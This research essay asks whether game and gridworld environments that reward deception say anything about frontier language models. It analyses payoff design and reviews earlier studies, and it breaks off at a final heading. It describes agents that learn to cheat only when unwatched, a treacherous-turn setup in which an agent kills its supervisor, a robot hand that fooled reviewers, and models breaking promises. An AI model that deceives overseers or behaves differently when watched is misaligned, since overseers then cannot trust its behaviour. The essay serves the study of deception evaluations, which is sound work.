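# Whether toy environments that reward deception tell us anything about frontier models

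## What are these environments, and what are they supposed to show?

A toy environment is a small artificial world with fixed rules and a score, which researchers build to study one kind of behaviour at a time. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, use these environments to study deception. The AI systems in them cross a small board, negotiate over a map of Europe, hide a secret role from the other players, or promise to cooperate and then choose in private. Much of the recent work tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Most of these are large language models (LLMs) such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which act over many steps through tools and messages, and researchers hope to learn something from toy environments about how such agents will behave. But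 in many of these environments deceiving the others is a good way to win, and researchers disagree about what they can infer about a model from a deceptive move it makes there.

### Four kinds of game

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects rewards. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published a set of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with boards no larger than ten by ten. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. In the gridworld closest to deception, the short way to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A coin flip decides at the start whether a supervisor is present, and stepping on the tile loses the agent 30 points only if one is. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, so they keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that always deducts points for the tile. *Discovering Agentic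 Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses the task, giving its agents a written description of the board. There, the unwatched shortcut earns 47 points on the visible score and 17 on the hidden one. Leike and colleagues compare an agent that takes the shortcut only when unwatched to the diesel cars that ran clean during emissions tests. Such an agent would mislead a real overseer, but it deceives no one in the game, because the only party it could deceive is the supervisor, which is just the result of a coin flip and has no beliefs.

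*Diplomacy* is a board game for seven players, each in charge of a European power. Every round begins with negotiation, much of it in private. Players then write secret orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once. A player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025; *SPIN-Bench*, 2025). A contested region goes to the unit with the most support, so players need allies, but promises are not enforceable and any player can deceive another about its next move. A language model plays through a harness, the software that supplies its observations, memory and prompts. The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) gives the model the state of the game, its goals, its relationships, the round's messages and a summary of its private diary. It also asks the model to write down which moves it has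 agreed to and whether it intends to make them. This gives researchers a useful record of intent, but it also reminds the model each time that it can break its word.

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to an opposing side. Examples include Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) adapts the last of these into a text game for language models. Five crewmates have tasks to finish, while two impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when they can. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to throw out. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or removing both impostors. Impostors win when they outnumber the crewmates or when 50 steps have passed. Almost all the deception is by the impostors, who mislead the crewmates about who the impostors are and what they have just done.

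A social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Researchers add cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect the score and bind nobody, so either player can promise to cooperate and then defect. Players whose interests overlap can also use the messages to inform each other without deception. Lorè and colleagues tested four small open models on this game and three related games, and mutual cooperation was 26 to 30 percentage points more common when the models could exchange messages.

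Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used a stricter format in which a public announcement was followed by a private choice. They assigned the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same temptations, and they described the other players' announcements in the prompt instead of having other models play. This allows clean comparisons between models, but it also means that each model broke a promise somebody else had written for it, and that its partners existed only in the prompt.

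### A network trained on one game, and a model that reads the rules

Two very different kinds of system have played these games. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early cases, calls them special-use and general-purpose. Its special-use examples include Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding. The agents that Leike and colleagues trained are also special-use, but far smaller. Each was a network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes that received the board as a table of numbers and learned over a million steps which moves brought reward. If such a network takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is away, the reward explains the whole behaviour, because the network had nothing else to learn it from.

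Frontier models have already been trained in ways that may affect how they behave in these games. Developers first train them on a vast body of human writing, which includes many examples of lying, fraud and bluffing. It also includes advice on some of the games themselves. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, point out that strategy guides for the familiar games are widely available online, so a model may be reproducing tactics it has memorised. Developers then train the model towards a helpful, honest and harmless persona. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that researchers have had trouble getting this persona to deceive at all. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call eliciting deception "surprisingly hard" and recommend social games for that reason. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, speculate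 that further training with reinforcement learning may have the opposite effect, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including deception.

Most of these studies give the language model the rules in a prompt, without training it on the game. Training on the score shaped every connection in the small network, but the language model only reads about the score in its instructions, so whether it plays to win depends on how it responds to them. A lie could therefore have several explanations. The model may be inclined to lie when lying is advantageous, it may be following the rules as a diligent assistant would, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

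### Deception, lying and what a test measures

Deception here means causing or maintaining a false belief in another in order to gain something. Lying means stating something one believes to be false. In the game Among Us, an impostor that has just killed a crewmate and says it was repairing the wiring has lied. Deception doesn't require a lie. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Language models often deceive this way. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that deception mostly took the form of equivocation,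 so a count of false statements would have missed most of it.

Individual studies define deception differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intend to influence another's decision and not believe the false thing the other comes to believe. A weak army that holds its ground so that the enemy will think it strong meets that test. Park and colleagues require only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which avoids the question of whether an AI system has intentions. Casey and colleagues also count an agent that keeps quiet about something the others need to know. Shi and colleagues count any departure from the announced move, including one that loses the player points and helps the group. Smith and colleagues count only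 deception that responds to what the target believes, which includes a poker player's bluff but excludes a stick insect's camouflage, because the insect looks like a stick whatever the predator believes.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates propensity with a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very timid player takes the $10 and a reckless one chases the $500, even though both may be able to work out the averages. More capability generally helps, but a propensity has to fall within the range that the task rewards. Hidden-role games reward a propensity to deceive, so a model that does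 poorly as an impostor may have lied clumsily or may have been reluctant to lie.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. How often a model wins as an impostor may not be a valid measure of deception, because under the rules above impostors also win when time runs out. A model that says nothing can move up a ranking based on these wins without fooling anyone, if the crewmates are slow. In a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark to separate real deception from wins by other means. It records what the agents believe at fixed points during the meetings.

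A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting that produced it. A model that lies when playing an impostor in a game may or may not tell a customer that it has tested software it never ran. Leike and colleagues described their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. This argument applies only to failures, since passing a simple check proves little. It also fits a small network better than a language model, which may misbehave in a toy world because it recognises that the world is a toy.

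### Four claims a result might support

The easiest claim to establish is that a model can deceive. One case is enough, provided that the model's own actions led another player to believe something false and that the prompt gave the rules without supplying the lie. How much skill the case shows depends on who was deceived. A failure to deceive is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because it may have been unwilling or the software connecting it to the game may have hindered it.

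To show that a system tends to deceive, researchers have to let it choose an honest strategy without too great a disadvantage, and they must not assign it a deceptive role. The test situations should also resemble those in which people will use the system. Olson and colleagues partly meet these conditions by letting each player choose secretly between cooperating and sabotaging, in settings that include a hospital and an insurance company. Even then, a single rate can mislead. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that such summary scores depend on the mix of situations in the test, and that test questions often aren't set in any situation with consequences.

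Some researchers use the games to test a detector or a remedy. A common detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's internal activations. To judge a probe, researchers need cases that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. Researchers know which players in a game are impostors, but impostors often tell the truth to gain trust, so the role is not a reliable label for any single statement. A remedy has to reduce deception in settings it was not built for, and leave the model able to do its work. Casey and colleagues report that two honesty methods from elsewhere reduced deception in their game, but users of frontier models need methods developed in games to work outside them.

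The most alarming claim is that training a model to win such a game makes it more deceptive elsewhere. To test this, researchers have to train a model on the game and compare its behavior on unrelated tasks before and after. Ideally, they would also train an identical copy for equally long on a game that rewards honesty. A study that only prompts a finished model cannot test this claim.

### The dispute

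Sceptics argue that lying in a game that rewards it doesn't show how a model behaves elsewhere, just as bluffing at poker doesn't show that a player cheats on their taxes. Olson and colleagues borrow a term from game design, the "magic circle", for the space in which players suspend ordinary social rules. They argue that models which recognise a game behave in ways that don't carry over to real use. Casey and colleagues concede part of this about their own game, Four Bridges. In it, four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Food is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. The rules ask every agent to maximise its score and tell the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, so dishonesty is rational, and a model that sees the situation as only a game may care less about the consequences.

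The other side answers that the same conditions occur in real work. According to Casey and colleagues, these conditions are that each agent has a goal, some have information that the others lack, and nobody tells any of them to deceive. Shi and colleagues have automated trading, supply chains and negotiation in mind. In a real purchase, for example, an agent buying for a client has reason to hide the client's highest price from the seller's agent. Olson and colleagues have doubts about games, but they think that tests of a single model acting alone are also far from real use. They responded to the magic circle by building another game with more ordinary settings.

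In Four Bridges, eight frontier models played the informed agent under identical rules. One behaved honestly in more than nine runs out of ten, while three never did, so the rules alone don't explain how the models behave. A sceptic could reply that the models may differ only in how readily they treat a prompt as a game, and that this difference might disappear when they deal with a real client.

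## Which design choices make deception the expected result?

In a game that rewards deception, a deceptive move may reveal only that the player was trying to win. A useful quantity for judging such moves is the gain from deceiving, written G. It is the expected score (V) of the best deceptive strategy minus that of the best honest strategy:

G = V(best deceptive strategy) − V(best honest strategy)

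When deceiving earns more points than playing honestly, a skilled player that cares only about its score will deceive, and so will a player that likes deceiving people. An observer who sees the lie can't tell which kind of player told it. Honest play would be more informative, because an honest player has either missed the better move or given up points to stay honest. When deceiving earns fewer points, deception is more informative, because the player has either miscalculated or wants something other than points.

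Shi and colleagues calculate something similar for every situation in their six games. They take the most a player could earn by departing from its announcement and subtract what it would earn by keeping to it, assuming that everyone else does as announced. Because the researchers wrote the announcements, this figure can be positive even when G is zero. In one of the games, going to a bar earns a player 10 points if fewer than half the players go and loses it 5 points otherwise. Suppose three of a model's four fellow players plan to go, and the researchers have announced that the model will go too. The model then does 5 points better by staying at home. If it had written its own announcement, it could have said it would stay at home and kept its word without losing any points. Models took nearly every profitable chance to break their word in this game, but this is weak evidence of dishonesty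 because the researchers had committed them to a bad plan.

### When listeners can believe cheap talk

The value of a lie depends on whether anybody believes it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, while the employer does not. If she most wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from it.

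Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases between these extremes. In a standard version of their model, a speaker knows a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The listener chooses an action and wants it to equal the number. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b, which both know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. If the listener believed exact claims, the speaker would add b to the number. The listener would learn to subtract b, the speaker would then add more, and exact claims would become meaningless.

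The speaker can still make vague claims credibly. When b is 0.12, it can report whether its number is below or above 0.26. A listener who hears "below" chooses the middle of that range, 0.13, and one who hears "above" chooses 0.63. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.26 would like the action to be 0.38, which is equally far from both, so either report suits it equally well. With a lower number it prefers the listener to hear "below", and with a higher number "above", so it never gains by lying. As the conflict grows, the speaker can credibly distinguish fewer ranges, from seven when b is 0.01 to two when b is 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, it can't credibly convey anything.

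The listener in this model allows for the speaker's bias, so the speaker never systematically misleads it. A conflict of interest makes the speaker vague, and deception benefits the speaker only when the listener is too trusting. Real listeners may well be too trusting, since Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the speaker's position. The models revealed almost everything, typically by reporting the number with b added. But the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to the logged messages, so it could subtract b. A speaker scores better against such a listener by being precise. When b is 0.12, revealing the number loses 0.014 points on average, while using the two vague categories loses about 0.050.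 Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their experiment can't show what models do when vagueness scores better. The design of this game made openness the expected result, as the design of Werewolf does for lying.

### A wolf among three players

Suppose that a hidden-role game has three players, one of whom is a wolf. The group talks and then ejects one player, and the wolf wins if it survives. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. An honest wolf admits its role when the others ask, and the two villagers outvote it, so the best honest strategy is worth 0. A lying wolf claims to be a villager, as the real villagers do. If nothing distinguishes the three, the villagers can only guess, and the wolf survives two times out of three:

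G = 2/3 − 0 = 2/3

Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, confirms that the villagers can't improve on a one-in-three chance of catching the wolf. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, points out that villagers who are in the majority can force a random choice, so the wolf can't improve on a 2/3 chance of winning. In Brand's analysis, the wolf's best plan during the discussion is to behave exactly like a villager, so every competent wolf deceives. Changing the mix of players makes deception less useful, but it still helps the wolf. If one of the three players is a detective, the wolf's chance of winning falls to 1/2, because the wolf must either claim to be the detective too or leave the real one above suspicion. With five players and no detective, it is 8/15.

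If the wolf can decline its role before play begins and collect 0.7 points, it has an honest strategy worth 0.7, and G falls to 2/3 − 0.7, or about −0.03. A wolf that maximizes points will then decline. But the margin is small, and real villagers don't guess at random. If a lying wolf survives with probability s, then G is s − 0.7, so lying is the better strategy whenever the wolf survives more than 70% of the time. Researchers need to measure s against the opponents they use, because villagers differ a lot in skill. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tested ten language models in a small Mafia game. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 51%.

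A penalty for lying has a similar effect. Suppose that the wolf can't decline, but loses c points if the others find out that it lied, which happens with probability q. The expected penalty is qc, so

G = 2/3 − qc

and the gain disappears once qc reaches 2/3. If the others discover the lie only by ejecting the wolf, q is 1/3 and the fine has to be 2 points, twice the value of winning. If the game reveals all roles at the end and fines every liar, q is 1 and a fine of 2/3 is enough.

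### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player first announces what it will do, and its partner cooperates if the player promises to cooperate and defects otherwise. A player that promises to cooperate and does so gets 3, one that honestly announces defection gets 1, and one that promises to cooperate but defects gets 5, so G = 5 − 3 = 2.

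This gain exists only because the partner acts on the promise. If the partner defects whatever it hears, a liar and an open defector both get 1. If the partner always cooperates, they both get 5. G is zero in either case. Farrell and Rabin argue that a rational partner would ignore the promise, because the speaker wants the partner to cooperate whether the speaker plans to cooperate or defect. A positive G in this game therefore depends on a partner that trusts too easily.

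Repetition can remove the gain even when the partner is trusting. Suppose that the partner cooperates until the player breaks a promise and then defects for ever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one, and it can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Then

honest play is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

breaking the first promise is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

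G = (2 − 4δ)/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.5, both strategies are worth 6. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and the broken promise only 14. Delaying the betrayal doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

Punishment deters lying only if it lasts more than one round. If the partner defects for one round and then forgives, the liar earns 5 + δ over the two rounds and the honest player earns 3 + 3δ, so the liar earns more whenever the discount factor δ is below 1. The players also must not know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a promise broken in that round. Lorè and colleagues ran their games for ten rounds without telling the models how many there would be.

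### Nine choices that affect the result

An assigned deceptive role takes away the honest way to win, which makes G large. It also means that the game measures skill. Costa and Vicente predict the mafia's chance of winning, p, from the abilities of three players:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The left side is the log odds of a mafia win. On the right, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. A model that lies badly and a model that is reluctant to lie would both get a low m. To measure propensity, researchers can let each player choose its role, but the choice needs to be fair. Players choose their roles in LieCraft, but Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that the deceptive role was worth 3 to 10 points more on average.

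With a win-or-lose reward, a player gets nothing for losing honestly, so researchers see its behavior at only one value of G, usually a high one. They could instead give the wolf h points for admitting its role, which makes G equal to 2/3 − h, and raise h in steps. A model that only maximizes points should start confessing when h passes 2/3. A model that confesses at h = 0.2 gives up almost half a point on average to be honest, while one that still lies at h = 0.9 gives up almost a quarter of a point to deceive, unless it has misunderstood the rules.

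Many games also have no penalty for being caught lying. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a broken promise had no consequences beyond its effect on that round's payoff. Economists often make a similar simplification. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most theories of direct communication into those in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and "cheap talk" theories, in which they can lie without any direct penalty. An agent at work is usually somewhere in between, because a client can check some of its claims. Researchers can vary the chance of discovery and the size of the fine while keeping the expected loss the same. A guaranteed fine of 0.6 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 6 are equivalent to a player that maximises its average score. A model that lies only under the second arrangement may be responding to how closely others are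 watching it.

Leaving out an option to abstain or disclose can also inflate G, because it can lower the payoff of the best honest strategy. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 2 if the employer hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if she keeps the answer to herself and the employer makes her a manager. Honesty earns her 2 if the rules only let her name a task, but 3 if she can also decline to comment.

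The available moves also affect which strategies succeed in whole populations. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) simulated simple programmed players that could signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent before choosing what to do. An earlier model included only four of the eight possible strategies, and the most successful defectors in a freely mixing population were those that signalled cooperation first. With all eight available, silent defectors did better. False promises therefore succeeded in the earlier model partly because the modellers had left out other strategies. In a game for language models, researchers can add a move for passing and a way to disclose information, and check that using them doesn't guarantee a loss.

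Labelling information as secret, as the rules of Four Bridges do, makes concealment harder to interpret, even though it doesn't change anyone's score. A model trained to respect confidentiality may withhold the information because of the label. Researchers can test this by keeping the payoffs the same and replacing the label with a statement that the player is free to share what it knows. If concealment becomes less common, the label was causing some of it.

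Prompts that suggest tactics cause a related problem. In the number-reporting experiment, no model used the vague categories that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts without a hint. When the prompt included the right number of categories, four models that reason at length before answering named a correct category in 20 to 99% of their messages. Across all eight models, the hint lowered the speaker's score in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A model may therefore follow a suggested tactic even when it lowers its score, and telling a lie that the prompt suggested is poor evidence that the model would have thought of the lie itself.

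Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave the models a hint with an impossible number of categories. GPT-5.5 largely followed it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash named a category from the correct set in 9 to 35% of its messages. Studies of deception would benefit from a similar control, in which researchers suggest a lie that loses points and see whether the model tells it. General encouragement may matter less than specific tactics, since telling the models to maximise their payoff had almost the same effect as telling them to be honest.

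A famous game with published strategy also leaves G unchanged, but a model playing it may be repeating advice it has read. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tried to prevent this by giving models the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma without its name, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Researchers could also change the rules so that the published advice loses, for instance by giving the win to a wolf that confesses. A model that still lies under those rules is probably following the published advice.

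Deception gains less when the listener expects lies. Suppose the partner in the one-round prisoner's dilemma believes a promise with probability t and otherwise defects. The liar then earns 1 + 4t on average. The best honest player earns 3t by keeping its promise or 1 by openly defecting, whichever is more. The difference, G, is 2 when the partner always believes the promise, 1.5 when it does so half the time, and zero when it never does. Lorè and Heydari told their players that messages were not binding and that they should interpret them cautiously. Such a warning makes listeners harder to fool, but speakers also learn from it that false promises are a normal part of the game. To separate these effects, researchers can keep the listener's behaviour fixed and change only what they tell the speaker about it.

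Finally, a scoring rule that counts silence as deception can change G without changing the game. Suppose the wolf says nothing about its role and the villagers still choose at random. The silent wolf survives two times out of three, as the lying wolf does. If silence counts as honest, the best honest strategy is worth 2/3 and G is zero, but if silence counts as deceptive, the best honest strategy is worth zero and G is 2/3. Casey and colleagues have a reason to count silence as deception in Four Bridges, where an agent that keeps quiet can leave the others to walk into the deadly room. But readers can compare such results with those of other studies only if researchers report false statements, misleading truths and silence separately.

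For any environment, a reader can first estimate G against the opponents the model actually faced, then go through the following questions.

| Question about the environment | What follows if the answer is yes | What researchers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules assign a deceptive role? | Honest play can't win, so G is high and the result measures skill | Let players choose or decline the role, with fair rewards |
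| Is the reward only a win or a loss? | Behaviour is visible at only one value of G | Pay for honest losses and raise the payment in steps |
| Is being caught free? | The expected penalty qc is zero, which keeps G high | Add a fine, or repeat the game with lasting punishment and no known last round |
| Does the prompt call information secret? | G stays the same, but concealment may be obedience | Say that the player may share the information |
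| Do the rules leave out abstaining or disclosing? | The best honest strategy is worth less, so G may be higher | Add both options and check what they pay |
| Does the prompt suggest tactics? | The result partly measures how well the model follows suggestions | Remove the tactics, or suggest a lie that loses points |
| Is there published strategy for the game? | The model may be repeating advice it has read | Disguise the game, or change the rules so that the usual advice loses |
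| Does the audience expect lies? | G is usually lower, but the speaker may see lying as normal | Vary the listener's trust and what the speaker knows about it |
| Does silence count as deception? | The reported rate rises, and G may rise with it | Report silence, misleading truths and false statements separately |

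## What did gridworlds and small trained agents show?

Before language models could play a game from its written rules, researchers studied deception in small agents that learned from a score, mostly between 2009 and 2019. Researchers now test language models in the same environments or rewrite the tasks as office work, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* does with a database migration and a compliance review. The older experiments remain useful because readers can compare what the agents learned with what the score already rewarded.

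### Learning to cheat only when unwatched

In the absent-supervisor gridworld, the agent loses points for crossing a forbidden tile only if a supervisor is present. The short way, over the tile, takes three steps and the long way nine, so the visible scores are:

| Route | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Short way | 17 | 47 |
| Long way | 41 | 41 |

The supervisor is present half the time. An agent that always takes the long way averages 41 points, and one that always takes the short way averages 32. The best strategy is to take the short way only when unwatched, which averages 44. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the task, and both learned this strategy. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm could account for a penalty it never received.

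A simplified learner shows how this happens. It keeps four estimates, one for each cell of the table, and all of them start at 0. After each run it moves the relevant estimate halfway towards the score it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (score − old estimate)

Suppose the agent tries each route once in each situation. With the supervisor present, its estimates are 8.5 for the short way and 20.5 for the long way. With the supervisor absent, they are 23.5 and 20.5. If it picks the route with the higher estimate, it takes the long way when watched and the short way when unwatched. It has learned this in four runs, and further runs only widen the differences between the estimates.

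None of the four numbers represents what the supervisor knows or believes. An engineer who reviewed only the watched runs could conclude that the agent always avoids the tile. This false belief would let the agent keep collecting the extra 6 points, but the learner's arithmetic would not change.

A trained agent has also fooled real people in a similar way. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained to grasp a ball, with human reviewers' approval as the reward. The reviewers saw the scene from one camera angle, and they approved when the hand hovered between the camera and the ball because it seemed to be holding the ball. The hand learned to do this although the system had no awareness of the reviewers. This is perhaps the early case closest to current practice, since developers also train language models on human approval.

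The rewards determine which strategy is best, but the learner still has to find it. Suppose the simplified learner always picks the route with the highest estimate and tries the long way first in both situations. Its estimates for the long way rise to 20.5 while those for the untried short way stay at 0, so it never cheats. If it tries the short way first, it never discovers the long way and crosses the tile even in front of the supervisor. The same rewards can therefore produce an agent that never cheats, one that cheats only when the supervisor is absent, or one that always cheats.

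### The treacherous turn

A treacherous turn happens when an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong to stop. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) describes one in a world borrowed from the Zelda video games. An agent wants hearts, and a shopkeeper gives it hearts from a machine in return for crystals. The agent could get more by running the machine itself, but a wall of ice surrounds it and the shopkeeper can kill the agent at any time. The agent needs a bow to reach some of the crystals, and the bow can also break the wall and kill the shopkeeper.

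Armstrong's essay works out what a treacherous turn would require, without training an agent. The agent must be able to overpower the shopkeeper, know that it can, and want to. The shopkeeper must be unaware of this, and the agent must know that the shopkeeper is unaware. Armstrong also warns that the simplicity of the world is misleading in one respect. This shopkeeper could stay safe with a simple rule about where the agent may carry the bow, but real supervisors wouldn't know which of an agent's many abilities to forbid.

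*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) implements the idea as a game of 200 steps. The agent earns 1 point for a heart, loses 10 for shooting at the shopkeeper without killing him, and loses 100 for using the machine while he is alive. For the first 100 steps, the agent's bow kills him half the time. After that, it has a bow that always does. After 2,000 games, the agent delivered crystals during the first half, then killed the shopkeeper and ran the machine. Nearly all of this behaviour follows from the rewards and the change of bow. Trazzi acknowledged that the agent had neither modelled the supervisor nor concealed its intentions, so it met few of Armstrong's conditions.

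Rohin Shah commented on Trazzi's post that the demonstration would be more convincing if the agent turned on the shopkeeper the first time, without learning from many games that doing so increased its reward. Another commenter suggested thinking of the first 1,999 games as taking place in the agent's mind before it acts for real. An agent that could plan might work this way, but Trazzi's agent had to learn from actual attacks, which a real supervisor would have noticed.

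Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Trazzi's agent, which used a larger version of the four-number table, had memorised a single sequence of moves and failed if it started from a different square. The researchers then randomised the layout, made betrayal more rewarding and trained neural networks on the game. The networks learned to deliver the crystals, stopped exploring and never discovered the betrayal, much like the simplified learner that tries the long way first.

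Ashcraft and colleagues could produce the turn only by training the agent to do it. In half of the training games the agent had no bow and earned points for deliveries, and in the other half it had the strong bow and earned points only for killing the shopkeeper and taking the hearts. When these agents received the bow partway through a game, they made deliveries first and then killed the shopkeeper in 75 to 88% of games, depending on the details of the training.

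The same team also trained networks in the absent-supervisor gridworld, with the supervisor present half the time. The networks behaved perfectly when the supervisor was present and always took the shortcut when it was absent. Ashcraft and colleagues don't count this as a true treacherous turn either, because the training rewarded each behaviour in its own setting. In the original gridworld, the supervisor is also present at random half the time, so by this standard the 2017 agents had also been taught to behave differently when unwatched.

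### Robots that stopped signalling

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) simulated 1,000 robots in groups of ten, using evolution instead of trial-and-error learning. Each robot gained a point for every moment it spent near food and lost one for every moment near poison. It could also flash a blue light without losing points. After each generation, the best fifth of the robots supplied the "genes" for the next.

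In the first experiment, the robots flashed blue light at random. Once they had evolved to find food and stay there, most of the light came from around the food, and other robots evolved to approach the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food at once. In the second experiment, the flashing could evolve too. The robots soon flashed less near food than near poison, and by the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% never flashed near food.

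Some robots kept flashing, and 11.2% did so more than half the time they were near food. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the lights became less informative, other robots responded to them less. Flashing then attracted fewer competitors, so there was less pressure to stop.

Mitri and colleagues had predicted the concealment from the rules, since each robot competed for itself in a group without relatives. Each controller consisted of 33 numbers that converted sensor readings directly into movement and light, so it could not represent what another robot believed. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* used a stronger term for the result than the scientists did. A robot that turns off its light keeps the others from learning about the food but does not give them a false belief about it.

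### Feigned interest, feints and bluffs

The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) negotiated with people in ordinary English. Two players divided a few books, hats and balls. Each knew only its own values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. Some then trained to score points by negotiating with a fixed copy of the imitation-trained agent. The strongest also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best average score.

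In one negotiation, the hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing. The agent first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats, and the human accepted. The agent got all 10 points and the human got 6. Under this scoring, a tactic like this would earn points whenever the other side rewarded a concession. The planning agent modeled only what its partner might say next, not what the partner believed.

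Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this feigned interest, but they give no rate and don't say how often the agents that had only imitated people did the same. Opening with a large demand is also common in haggling, so some of these cases may be weak examples of deception. The strongest agent also did much worse against people than against the fixed imitator. Its average score fell from 8.3 points to 4.6, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 94% to 57%, because many people preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent that had only learned to imitate averaged 4.7 points against people.

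Besides Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, Park and colleagues' survey includes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map. AlphaStar sent troops to one place as a distraction while planning to attack elsewhere. The game rewards such feints, but AlphaStar may not have invented them, since it first learned by imitating human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

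Pluribus, which learned poker by playing against copies of itself, is a clearer case of discovery. Brown and Sandholm built it for six players, as they report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, though Park and colleagues describe it as a champion of two-player poker. Brown told Popular Science, in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that if the program bet only on good hands, its opponents would know to fold.

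Simple arithmetic shows how much bluffing the game requires. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. An opponent who calls wins 200 if the bet is a bluff and loses 100 if it isn't, so calling and folding are equally good when one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less, the opponent can safely fold, and if the player bluffs more, the opponent profits by calling. A good player therefore has to bluff at about this rate. An opponent who knows the rate is uncertain about each hand but isn't systematically misled.

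### Language models on the old boards

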